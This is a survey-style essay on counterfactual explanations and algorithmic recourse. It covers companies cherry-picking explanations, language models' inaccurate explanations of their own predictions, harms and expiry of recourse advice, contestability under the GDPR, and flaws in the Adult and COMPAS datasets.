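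The loss of accuracy in the first row seems to affect the manipulator, whose model has to distort the results of a noisier search. An honest company wouldn't have to retrain its model if an auditor added noise.

The second row suggests that the five or so features usually used from COMPAS would leave little room for this kind of manipulation. Adult has more features, but still far fewer than 99. On the German data, where the search could change seven numerical features, the reductions were only about twofold.

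### Taking the choice away from the company

One response is to use a search that leaves no choice among explanations, such as the single-feature search behind PreCoF. Anyone who runs it on the same model with the same list of values will get the same result. It finds no explanation for people who would need to change two features at once, but a company can't hide one single-feature explanation by choosing another.

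For longer explanations, an exact solver such as the one by Karimi and colleagues needs no starting point or random seed, though somebody still has to choose the distance measure. It should also defeat the manipulation by Slack and colleagues, because the easier explanation in their models lies close to the original record, and a solver that rules out every nearer record can't miss it and return a distant one. Slack and colleagues call for methods with such guarantees. Most methods don't use exact solvers because these can be slow on large models.

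A second reply is to fix the rules in advance. Hinns and colleagues want each industry to agree on a distance function, a method and a list of features that explanations may change. If the method uses random numbers, companies would declare their seeds beforehand or report results over many seeds. They would also state the search limit in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer searches further in the same time.

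If the rules are published, however, a company that knows exactly which search an auditor will run can train a model so that the search gives misleading results. Slack and colleagues assume this knowledge in their attack and consider that realistic, because public agencies often publish their tests. They leave open whether a model trained against one search would also produce misleading results under another. If it usually doesn't, an auditor could run the published search to keep results comparable and a second, undisclosed one as a check.

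Auditors who can query the model can take a simpler approach: ignore the company's explanations and run attribute flips themselves. Their conclusions about the model then don't depend on whether the company cherry-picked its explanations, though cherry-picking still matters for the people who received them. This works only if the company gives auditors the model it really uses, and an outsider who has only published explanations can't do it.

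### Language models that explain their own predictions

A language model can classify a record described in ordinary sentences and then generate an explanation of what would have changed its answer. It does this without a separate search, so the explanation may not be a valid counterfactual. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations with seven models and an income task much like Adult's.

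Each model predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 2018, given only the person's age and education. The researchers got a prediction for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they knew the nearest true counterfactual for each. They then asked the model to change the person's details so that it would have made the other prediction, and gave the changed details to the same model in a new conversation.

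| Request | Revised record reverses the prediction, average of seven models | Revised record is a nearest counterfactual, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that reverses the prediction | 97% | 0–20% |
| The smallest such change | 36% | 4–32% |

Without further instructions, the models proposed changes that would alter the decision but were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but its changes overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16% of the greatest possible distance. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small, and nearly two thirds of the explanations were false.

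Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures and found that unstable predictions explain little. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed explanations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, at least for the models trained to reason at length, which almost always picked the closest of four records correctly. In its written reasoning on a similar task about house prices, one such model treated the classifier as a separate system whose answers it could not check. Telling that model to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

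All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. More capable models did not do clearly better in the study, but that is weak evidence about current systems. A model that can send queries to a fresh copy of itself could also run an ordinary search instead of guessing.

Age was one of the two features, so a false explanation could lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate the effect of age on the model's answer. The explanation might be wrong that being five years older would have changed the answer, or it might cite education when a small change in age would have been enough. The auditor can detect the first error with a single query by submitting the revised record in a new conversation. To detect the second, the auditor also has to try other ages.

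## What happens to people who receive such explanations

A rejected applicant can end up worse off by acting on an explanation, even if it is correct, honestly chosen and possible to follow. The recommended change may reverse the model's prediction without improving the person's real situation. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the person makes the change. An explanation may also affect people who never act on it, by changing how they judge the decision and how likely they are to challenge it.

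The evidence for the first two harms comes from simulations and from models retrained on old records. Nobody in those studies received advice, followed it and applied again, so the studies show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

### Advice that changes only the prediction

Three of DiCE's four explanations for the single 22-year-old in Adult included getting married. If she married, a model trained on Adult might predict a higher income for her, but her employer would have no reason to pay her more. A lender that relied on the prediction would be lending to someone whose salary had not changed.

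König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish between acceptance, when the prediction changes, and improvement, when the real outcome changes. They imagine a hospital that uses symptoms and other details to predict which visitors have Covid. Cough drops might change the prediction for an infected visitor, but the visitor would still be infected. A vaccination would lower the real risk as well as the predicted one.

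An ordinary counterfactual search can't tell cough drops from a vaccine, because its only condition is that the model's prediction changes. König and colleagues replace that condition with one about the real outcome Y:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a | x) ≥ γ,

where γ is how confident the person wants to be that the action will work. The search considers only causes of the outcome, since changing an effect, such as a cough, does nothing to its cause.

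The new condition doesn't mention the model at all, but people who improve will usually be accepted if the model is accurate. Suppose the model's average score for people who take an action equals their real chance of success, γ, and the model accepts anyone who scores above t. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so too many rejections would pull the average below γ. The share of people accepted must therefore be at least

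(γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, that is 90%.

The researchers compared methods on four simulated populations, some modelled on real situations. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from facts such as a university degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals only recommended that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for example by uploading more often, and almost nobody who did so became a better programmer. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which took applicants more effort but usually improved their skill.

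Success rates near zero occur only when the population has a shortcut that is easier than real improvement. In a population where every feature caused the outcome, a causal method designed only to get people accepted improved the outcome for about half of them. It did no better because it recommended only enough change to reach the model's 50% threshold.

To use the new method on Adult, a researcher would need to know which features cause income. That is largely a matter of judgement, as it is with the causal graphs for counterfactual fairness. If the graph had an arrow from marriage to income, the method could recommend marriage.

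Some rejected applicants don't need to improve, such as a woman who would have repaid a loan but whom the model rejected for being unmarried. König and colleagues accept that fooling a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

### More approvals and more mistakes

Counterfactual advice can lead to more wrong decisions even when the people who follow it really improve. The nearest counterfactual usually lies at the model's decision boundary, where an accurate model is least sure of the outcome. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) studies what happens when many people move to that boundary.

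If a lender rejects 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying a loan, it makes about ten mistakes. If they all follow the advice in their explanations, they move to the decision boundary and get their loans. When the changes affect their actual ability to repay, each has a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender makes about 50 mistakes. When the changes affect only their records, the chance is still 10%, and the lender makes about 90 mistakes. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, errors increase in both cases if the original model is as accurate as possible.

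The researchers call recourse harmful whenever it increases errors, but under that measure, refusing a reliable borrower is as bad as lending to someone who defaults. In the example with real changes, the number of people who can repay a loan rises from ten to 50, and all 50 have loans. The other 50 people have debts they can't pay. Whether the applicants are better off as a group depends on how much worse a default is than a refusal. They suggest later work could give lenders and applicants different losses.

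They also tested several models on Adult. The table shows some of the results for counterfactuals found with Wachter and colleagues' method.

| Model | Error rate without recourse | Error rate if everyone rejected follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21% | 30% |
| Boosted trees | 15% | 5% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 23% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% | 76% |
| Neural networks of five sizes | 16% | 27–38% |

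No one in Adult actually made the suggested changes, so the researchers used a separate model to estimate each altered record's chance of a high income, then drew an income at random from that estimate. They assumed that the changes were real, so a person who married would become as likely to have a high income as a similar person who was already married. Errors increased for most models even in this case, which is the more favorable of the two.

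Boosted trees are the clear exception. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that errors may fall when a model is hardly better than guessing for the people it rejects, but boosted trees had the lowest initial error rate in the table. The search method also seems to matter. The boosted trees' error rate rose slightly with a second method and more than doubled with a third, although both results varied a lot between runs.

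A lender that expects applicants to follow advice could raise its threshold in advance. Suppose it normally approves scores of 60 and above, and knows that anyone up to five points below the threshold will do what the explanation recommends. If it raises the threshold to 65, it lends to the same people as before, but those who scored between 60 and 65 now have to make changes to get a loan they would have got anyway. If the changes make them more likely to repay, the lender benefits. Otherwise, their effort achieves nothing. Fokkema and colleagues derive this mathematically and don't claim to have observed a lender doing it.

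### Advice that expires

An applicant advised to get a degree may need years to finish it, and the lender may retrain its model several times before the applicant returns. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca et al., 2023) describes earlier research that uses the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for cases where advice was valid when given but no longer works because the company has updated its model.

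In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models on 8,395 real bail records from 1978 and generated advice for the people those models classified unfavourably. They then trained the same kinds of model on 8,595 records from 1980 and measured how often the new models would still classify people unfavourably after they had followed all the advice.

| Model | Accuracy, 1978 and 1980 | Advice that failed, Wachter and colleagues' method | Advice that failed, Ustun and colleagues' method |
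|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94%, 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Linear support vector machine | 81%, 79% | 100% | 3% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Large neural network | 99%, 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Random forest | 99%, 100% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Boosted trees | 100%, 100% | 0.5% | 0% |

The two logistic regressions were about equally accurate, yet nearly all the advice from the first failed with the second. So a company can't assume that its old advice still works just because the new model is accurate. Accuracies of 99% or more are also suspiciously high for bail decisions. Some feature may have almost revealed the outcome, so the very low failure rates in the last three rows might not carry over to harder problems.

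Advice that asks for the smallest possible change is especially fragile because it leaves the person barely over the boundary. Rawal and colleagues derive a simple formula for linear models. Suppose the distance by which people clear the boundary follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ, and the boundary then moves against them by δ. The share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ).

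If the decision boundary moves by the average margin by which people had cleared it, 63% of the advice fails. If it moves a fifth as far, 18% fails. A lender can make its advice last longer by recommending larger changes, but applicants then have to do more, and some will do more than they needed to.

The person's circumstances can change even if the model doesn't. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has to get a degree before she can have a loan. By the time she graduates, other things in her record may have changed too. Giving her new advice may not solve the problem, because it will also take time to carry out.

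The researchers added invented trends, including a steady drift and a seasonal cycle, to Adult, COMPAS and a loan dataset, and kept each model fixed. They then tested advice at several later points in the simulation.

| Data | Ordinary counterfactuals that work at first | 10 steps later | 20 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 56% | 75% | 43% |
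| Loans | 92% | 46% | 50% | 13% |

(These counterfactuals already included a small safety margin. A larger one helped a little on all three datasets, but on COMPAS still only 51% worked at the end.)

De Toni and colleagues chose the trends, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly advice would expire in a real court or bank. They developed a method that forecasts how a person's record will change and bases its advice on that forecast. After 50 steps, its advice worked 96% of the time on Adult, 78% on COMPAS and 72% on the loan data, where results varied widely between runs. The past and future data came from the same simulated process, which gave the forecasts an advantage that a bank might not have. Testing the problem properly would require records of people who reapply for loans, which banks generally don't share.

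### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the employer who judges programmers by their GitHub activity. If many applicants start using tools that produce daily activity automatically, activity stops being a sign of skill, the retrained model no longer relies on it, and the applicants are rejected again.

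The researchers simulated this with data on college students, using a model that predicted first-year grades. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice they received. Among those people, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% if they had used ordinary counterfactuals, but didn't fall if they had used the improvement-focused method. As in the earlier simulations, the researchers had made shortcuts easier than real improvement, so this is close to a worst case.

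Another of their examples shows that good advice can fail in the same way. An employer knows whether applicants have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub, but can't see their level of autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across applicants.

| Applicants | Who is qualified | Who is active on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Without a degree | Those with autonomy above 0.55 | Only the qualified ones |
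| With a degree | Those with autonomy above 0.45 | Everyone |

The model accepts any group in which at least half the members are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

Those rejected applicants then get degrees. None of them has autonomy above 0.55, so the degree makes only 18% of them qualified, those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55. In the data, the new graduates look exactly like the original ones. Once the new graduates make up more than about 14% of all graduates in the training data, fewer than half of all graduates are qualified, and the retrained model rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree from the start.

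König and colleagues show that this can't happen under certain assumptions about how causes and effects are related. Improvement-focused advice kept working in all their experiments. They advise companies against using standard counterfactual explanations as recommendations.

A company could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes. But König and colleagues (2022) point out that if following the advice doesn't lead to real improvement, the promise commits the company to decisions it knows to be wrong. A bank may be willing to do that for a few applicants, but probably not for thousands.

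### What other people make of the explanation

A counterfactual explanation also influences people who can't act on it, such as a judge or a member of the public who wants to know whether a system is fair. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on COMPAS data to study how different styles of explanation affect people's judgements of fairness. One style gave the prediction the model would have made if the defendant had been white.

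The researchers asked whether people judge some explanations to be fairer than others and, separately, whether some are better at revealing that a model is unfair. It is good for an explanation to make a system seem fair only if the system is fair, and harmful otherwise. In the invented model that adds 0.4 to the score of everyone in group B, a person in that group with three priors can be told that the decision would have been different with either one prior fewer or membership in group A. Both explanations are true, but the first sounds like an ordinary reason and the second sounds like discrimination.

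Dodge and colleagues chose criminal justice because it provokes strong reactions about fairness even among the general public. They were not studying people who use COMPAS at work. Their experiment therefore concerns how a decision looks to an outsider, not what a defendant would do after receiving the explanation.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby and colleagues, 2022) studies how judges respond to counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants before trial. The question in the title is reasonable, because a judge has to decide what to do with the person in court, and it may seem irrelevant that a different person with a shorter record would have received a lower score.

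A counterfactual explanation of a risk score gives a judge information about the tool rather than the defendant. Suppose a judge learned that changing one minor entry would move a defendant from high risk to low risk. The judge would know nothing new about the defendant, but would have a reason to put less weight on the score. If the entry was race, the judge would have a reason to distrust the tool for every defendant. A bare statement such as "if X had been different, the score would have been lower" leaves the judge to work out these implications.

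Neither study followed real defendants or loan applicants who had received an unfavourable decision, so neither can show whether explanations lead such people to give up or appeal. A reasonable-sounding explanation could plausibly discourage someone with good grounds for complaint, and an explanation that mentions race could plausibly have the opposite effect.

### Whether a counterfactual gives grounds for complaint

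Recourse assumes that the decision was right and the person has to change, whereas someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong and the company has to change it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. By that standard, an explanation can give someone good advice about what to change without helping them appeal.

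Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine when a decision is wrong by the company's own standards. Write p(x) for the true probability that someone with features x will repay a loan, and τ for the threshold the lender has chosen. The lender should approve the loan if

p(x) > τ.

What it actually checks is whether

p̂(x̃) > τ,

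where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the record in the lender's files. Either can be mistaken. And even a decision that follows correctly from the features can turn out wrong, because some people with poor prospects do repay.

A counterfactual explanation can reveal a mistake when it conflicts with a rule people accept, such as that very similar people should get the same decision. One might say that two women with the same age, priors and charge should get the same prediction whatever their race. The model gave the woman from Broward County and her hypothetical white counterpart different predictions, so on this view it must be wrong about at least one of them.

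The model may instead be wrong about the white woman. In that case the prediction for the real defendant was right, and a court that treated the two alike would classify both as future reoffenders. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict means there is an error somewhere near the person's record, but not necessarily in the decision about that person. Most models make mistakes somewhere nearby, so a company could admit the error and still refuse to change its decision. The rule that similar people should be treated alike also has exceptions. For example, a lender can treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

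They compare this with other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A very similar record gets the other decision | Some decision near this one is wrong |
| LIME finds that a feature counts in the wrong direction, such as a larger loan request helping | Some estimate near this one is wrong |
| Equally good models disagree about the person | A minimum chance that this decision is wrong |
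| The record contains a mistake, and correcting it reverses the prediction | This decision is wrong, if the model is right |
| New information about the person changes what the lender should conclude | This decision is wrong, given all the evidence |

The third row relies on the many arbitrary choices developers make during training. Suppose a lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, and 70 of them reject an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The lender would have to draw the 100 models without looking at her record. Otherwise, it could pick ones that agreed with its decision. This evidence might have helped the Broward woman. The model that classified her had a small training set, so others of similar accuracy could easily have disagreed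 about her.

Mistakes in the record are the most straightforward grounds for an appeal. A lender's database may be out of date, or may include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. To show that the mistake affected the decision, the person needs to know what the model predicts for the correct record. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to submit a limited number of altered records to the model. Each query is also a counterfactual, but the person chooses it, and it describes their actual circumstances rather than the closest profile the model would accept.

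The last row covers facts that were not among the model's inputs. For example, a student whose essay a program flags for cheating can show a professor earlier drafts. The researchers prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less, which supports considering such evidence. But the lender's existing model has no input for it, so a person would have to decide how much it matters.

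All of this concerns accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, including the Broward woman's main one, that the model used a protected attribute. She can object that her race counted against her without showing that the prediction was inaccurate. The attribute flip is strong evidence for that objection, even if it is weak evidence that she won't reoffend.

In their paper on improvement, König and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for challenging decisions. They describe someone who can't attend an event because a model predicts a high risk of Covid, based partly on the person's country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated would help that person get in next time, but to challenge the decision, the person needs to know that the predicted risk would have been lower with another country of origin.

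### What the law requires

As Freiesleben and colleagues explain, Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). The GDPR contains very little detail on how contesting a decision should work.

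Researchers have mostly read the article as supporting a right to an explanation, which would help people contest decisions. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly as a way for companies to meet the GDPR's requirements. In February 2025, the Court of Justice's judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) dealt with telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

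A company could therefore argue that a counterfactual fulfils its duty to explain, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are not enough for the right to contest a decision, because they don't give people adequate grounds for reversing it. They believe the GDPR already supports broader rights. Under Article 22, people can express their point of view, which could include submitting new evidence. Under Recital 71, which helps to interpret the article, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The researchers think this supports giving people access to their own records and to information about whether equally good models disagree. They present this as an interpretation of the law, and it does not bind courts.

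The notices in which American lenders give their principal reasons for refusing credit have a similar weakness. An applicant who is told "short credit history" learns what counted against her, but not whether the lender has her history right or whether another equally accurate model would have approved her.

Companies object to the broader rights because training many models costs money, and each would have to meet the same standards as the one in use. Letting applicants query a model may also reveal how it works, and someone has to read any new evidence people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't support appeals, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. They acknowledge their proposals work best when both sides want an accurate decision. When a company doesn't want to be corrected, it is unclear who should supply the evidence and who should settle the dispute.

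If people could query the model, an applicant could also flip an attribute such as race or sex in her own record and see whether the decision changed, whatever explanation the lender had chosen to give her. But if the lender had removed race and sex from the model and kept close proxies, the decision would stay the same, and she could easily take that as proof that it was fair.

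## What Adult and COMPAS can and cannot test

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* surveyed the datasets used in 558 fairness articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appears in 118 of the articles, COMPAS in 81, and German Credit, in third place, in 35. The articles used 226 datasets in all, more than 100 of which appear only once.

Adult and COMPAS are convenient for testing new methods. Both are public and small, and both include race, sex and age. They mix numbers with categories, which a counterfactual search must handle. The outcome is also more common in some groups than in others, so a method has a disparity to detect. According to Ding and colleagues, the first fairness paper to use Adult dates from 2009, and its researchers chose the dataset partly because it had protected attributes.

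Habit and peer review also helped make Adult and COMPAS standard test datasets, as *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes for COMPAS. Once an influential paper has tested its method on a dataset, other researchers use the same dataset so that they can compare results, and reviewers may reject a paper that leaves it out. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment in response to reviewers, so they use what they can get in that time, a free file with columns for race and sex.

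Researchers still test on both datasets. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) tested a new version of DiCE on them, with the same numbers of features as the original. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, May 2026) used both to study what happens to advice when a company compresses its model. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, June 2026) compared 27 search methods on four datasets, including these two.

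### The $50,000 threshold

Adult's threshold of $50,000 was high for 1994, when the median income in the United States was $26,000, and a much smaller share of women and Black Americans reached it than of people in general. A model can therefore be accurate for women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was right for 92.7% of the women in Adult, compared with 85% of everyone, but predicting a low income for every woman would have been right about 89% of the time.

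The archive's file gives only which side of $50,000 each person's income was on, so nobody can change the threshold using that file alone. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey records, which include actual incomes. They then tried thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model for each. Accuracy and the gaps between groups changed substantially with the threshold. Equalising the share of high-income predictions across groups reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000.

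That work did not cover counterfactual explanations, but moving the threshold changes how far people are from it, and the change is not equal across groups. An invented example with five men and five women shows this, using dollars for simplicity to measure how far each person falls short of the threshold.

| | Incomes | Average shortfall below $50,000 | Average shortfall below $26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
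| Men | $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $55,000, $70,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Women | $15,000, $25,000, $28,000, $35,000, $52,000 | $24,250 | $6,000 |

An auditor would report a higher burden for women than for men at the first threshold and equal burdens at the second, even though nobody's income had changed. The burdens that researchers have measured on Adult all depend on an income cutoff that the dataset's creators chose in the 1990s for other reasons.

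Adult's capital gains column can distort distances too. The Census Bureau capped recorded gains at $99,999 to protect people's privacy. Range scaling uses this cap as the top of the scale, so a gain of $8,614 adds less than 0.09 to the distance, while a new occupation adds 1. Several methods suggested that gain to the widow born in France. It counts as a small change under range scaling, though few people in her position could have made it.

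### Missing decisions

The label in Adult records what people earned, not a decision someone made about them. Yet studies call a prediction of low income a rejection, and Ahmed and colleagues make the high-income class the goal of recourse.

This affects how to read an explanation that changes someone's sex. If a model predicts lower incomes for women, it may be right about incomes in 1994. "Had you been a man, the model would have predicted a high income" could then be evidence of how employers treated women, which the model only reproduces. A similar statement about a loan would be an accusation that the lender discriminated. Studies that treat Adult as a lending dataset present possible evidence about employers as if it were evidence against a lender.

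A real lender would train its model to predict repayment rather than income, and a feature may not predict both in the same way. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes Adult's task of predicting income from the dataset's features as contrived and probably of little social use.

ProPublica's file contains COMPAS scores and later arrests, but it doesn't clearly indicate whether the court released a defendant before trial. When Mothilal and colleagues equate a more favorable prediction for the Broward woman with release on bail, they assume that a judge would have followed the prediction and that she could have paid. Bao and colleagues point out that judges often depart from such recommendations and that many defendants granted bail can't afford it.

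The COMPAS label, rearrest within two years, doesn't fit pretrial release decisions very well. A court making that decision needs to predict what a defendant will do until the case ends, but the label also counts arrests after that. Bao and colleagues also report that some papers treat a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome, because the dataset codes rearrest as the "positive" class. A counterfactual search set up that way would look for changes that raise a defendant's predicted risk.

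### What a prior offence records

One of DiCE's explanations for the Broward woman removes one prior offence and reduces her charge. The count of priors depends on what the police did as well as on what she did, so the explanation is not a statement about her conduct alone. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said she could infer little from three past arrests on a Black man's record, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, whereas three arrests on a white man's record suggested something serious.

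If Broward County was anything like that, "one prior fewer" removes a crime from one defendant's record but, from another's, an arrest that a white neighbour would have avoided. Even if the model and the search both worked perfectly, the explanation would present the enforcement bias as the defendant's own doing.

The direction of the bias varies by offence, though. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police actively look for, such as drug and traffic crimes. For violent crime, they analysed about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. Much of that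 difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of the offenders were Black.

Florida wasn't one of the 16 states. Without knowing what a defendant's prior offences were, nobody can say whether the count overstates or understates what that person did compared with others.

Using arrests to measure reoffending also distorts the label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 300 of those in group B but only 200 in group A. A model trained on rearrest will correctly predict a higher rate of rearrest for group B. Changing a person's group from B to A will lower the prediction, but both groups reoffend at the same rate, so a court that read the prediction as the chance of another crime would be misled. A model can also have equal error rates when measured against arrests but unequal ones when measured against offences. The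 dataset can't show this because it has no record of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

Some methods carry this problem into the counterfactual. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024) build a version of each person as a member of another group by preserving rank, much as fairadapt does, but they rank people only against others with the same recorded outcome. On COMPAS, this method would give a Black defendant who was rearrested values typical of white defendants who were rearrested. If police arrested the two groups for different conduct, the method would treat people who had behaved differently as equivalent.

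The COMPAS race column lists Hispanic as a race, while the census treats it as an ethnicity that a person of any race can have. DiCE suggests that the Broward woman be Hispanic instead of African-American, but many people are both. Bao and colleagues also cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as Black. Changing the recorded race still tests the model, but it's less clear which real people the new category describes.

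COMPAS also raises a privacy problem, because ProPublica's file includes defendants' names alongside their race and criminal history. Some counterfactual methods return the record of the nearest real person with the opposite prediction. On COMPAS, a defendant could therefore be shown another defendant's record as an explanation, and anyone with the file could look up whose it was.

### A thousand extra recidivists

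*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, by the economist Matias Barenstein, traces the cutoff error in ProPublica's data. ProPublica's criminal records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. The reporters correctly removed the people in this group who had no new arrest, but kept those who did. As a result, the file contains 998 people assessed after April 1, 2014, all of them recidivists.

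Many later studies contain the same error. Removing those 998 people lowers the rearrest rate from 51% to 43% among Black defendants and from 39% to 30% among white defendants. The false positive rates behind ProPublica's headline don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. However, the higher-risk label looks less reliable, since 55% of the Black defendants and 49% of the white defendants given that label in the corrected data were rearrested.

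For counterfactual explanations, the main effect is probably on how much has to change. The extra people had about the same mix of low and higher scores as the other recidivists, which suggests that they were similar people whom the file simply counts too often. In that case the error multiplies everyone's odds of rearrest by about the same factor, 3,251/2,253, or 1.44. In a logistic regression, that raises every score by

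ln(1.44) ≈ 0.37.

In the invented model, where each prior adds 0.2, this is equivalent to almost two priors. Someone in group A with seven priors and no felony charge scores 0.4 and would need three fewer priors to score below 0. If the model's constant fell from −1 to −1.37, that person would need only one fewer.

The error matters less for whether an explanation changes a defendant's race. Based on the counts in the two versions of the file, it raises the log-odds of rearrest by 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.41 for white defendants, so the difference between the groups barely changes. But a model that used the assessment date could learn that everyone assessed after April 1, 2014 was rearrested, and a counterfactual search might then suggest an earlier assessment date as the change that would lower a defendant's predicted risk.

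### Five features or twenty-nine

Two papers can both report results "on COMPAS" and have little in common beyond the source of their records.

| Study | Features from ProPublica's file | Treatment of race and sex in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mothilal and colleagues | 5 | Free to change unless the user locks them |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 7 after encoding | Locked |
| Nemirovsky and colleagues | 29 | Changed in some results |
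| Gupta and colleagues | 402 | No permitted set of actions |

The choice of features affects how much a model depends on race. Suppose each juvenile offence adds 0.3 to a person's true risk score, race adds nothing, and people in racial group B have one more juvenile offence on average than people in group A with the same adult record. A linear model that includes juvenile offences gives race no weight. A model fitted without that column adds roughly 0.3 for group B, because race now partly predicts the missing offence count. Flipping the race attribute would change the second model's score but not the first's, although both models were fitted to data on the same people.

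DiCE's five COMPAS features leave out juvenile offences and reduce the charge to felony or misdemeanour, while Nemirovsky and colleagues' 29 features include what the charge was for. The counterfactual that changes the Broward woman's race to Caucasian may partly reflect what the researchers left out. If so, that would point to a different remedy, but it wouldn't make the prediction fair to her. Comparing the number of race changes in the two studies can't show that one search is more prone to them, because the models, features and distances all differ.

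Studies also disagree about whom to include. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the file has no standard preparation beyond ProPublica's own cleaning steps, which don't fix the cutoff error. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) looked at 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers and found that researchers commonly remove small minorities or merge them into one "other" group. A counterfactual search can't change anyone's race to Hispanic if the researcher has deleted every Hispanic defendant. Merging groups can also hide opposite effects, since changing a defendant's race to "other" might help in one version of the data and hurt in another.

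For 47 of the 280 uses, the papers and their code gave Simson and colleagues too little information even to guess which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

### The case for a shared test

These faults matter little if the question is only how well a search works. A search needs a model with two outcomes, and whether the label means "reoffended" or "the police made an arrest" doesn't affect whether it finds the nearest record. Yahyati and colleagues tested whether recommended changes still lead to the same prediction after quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. On Adult, 12.1% of the changes gave a different prediction after an ordinary compression method, compared with 6.1% after theirs. This comparison is useful even to readers with no interest in predicting incomes above $50,000.

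Testing methods on a shared dataset also makes it possible to see when a failure comes from the method itself. Ahmed and colleagues ran every method on the same prepared records and models. One method, CFVAE, succeeded for all the COMPAS defendants they tried when the model was linear, but for only 38% when it was a neural network. If CFVAE and a rival method had each been tested on a different dataset, nobody could have told whether the methods or the data caused a difference in their results.

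*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses this defence in reply to Bao and colleagues. The paper improves on an earlier method that used COMPAS, so it reports COMPAS results for comparison, but warns that they are technical and that reliable ground truth doesn't exist. This seems reasonable for one paper, but if every paper does the same, researchers will never stop using COMPAS. Familiar data also offer some protection against cheating, because readers know the researchers didn't invent the data to suit their algorithm.

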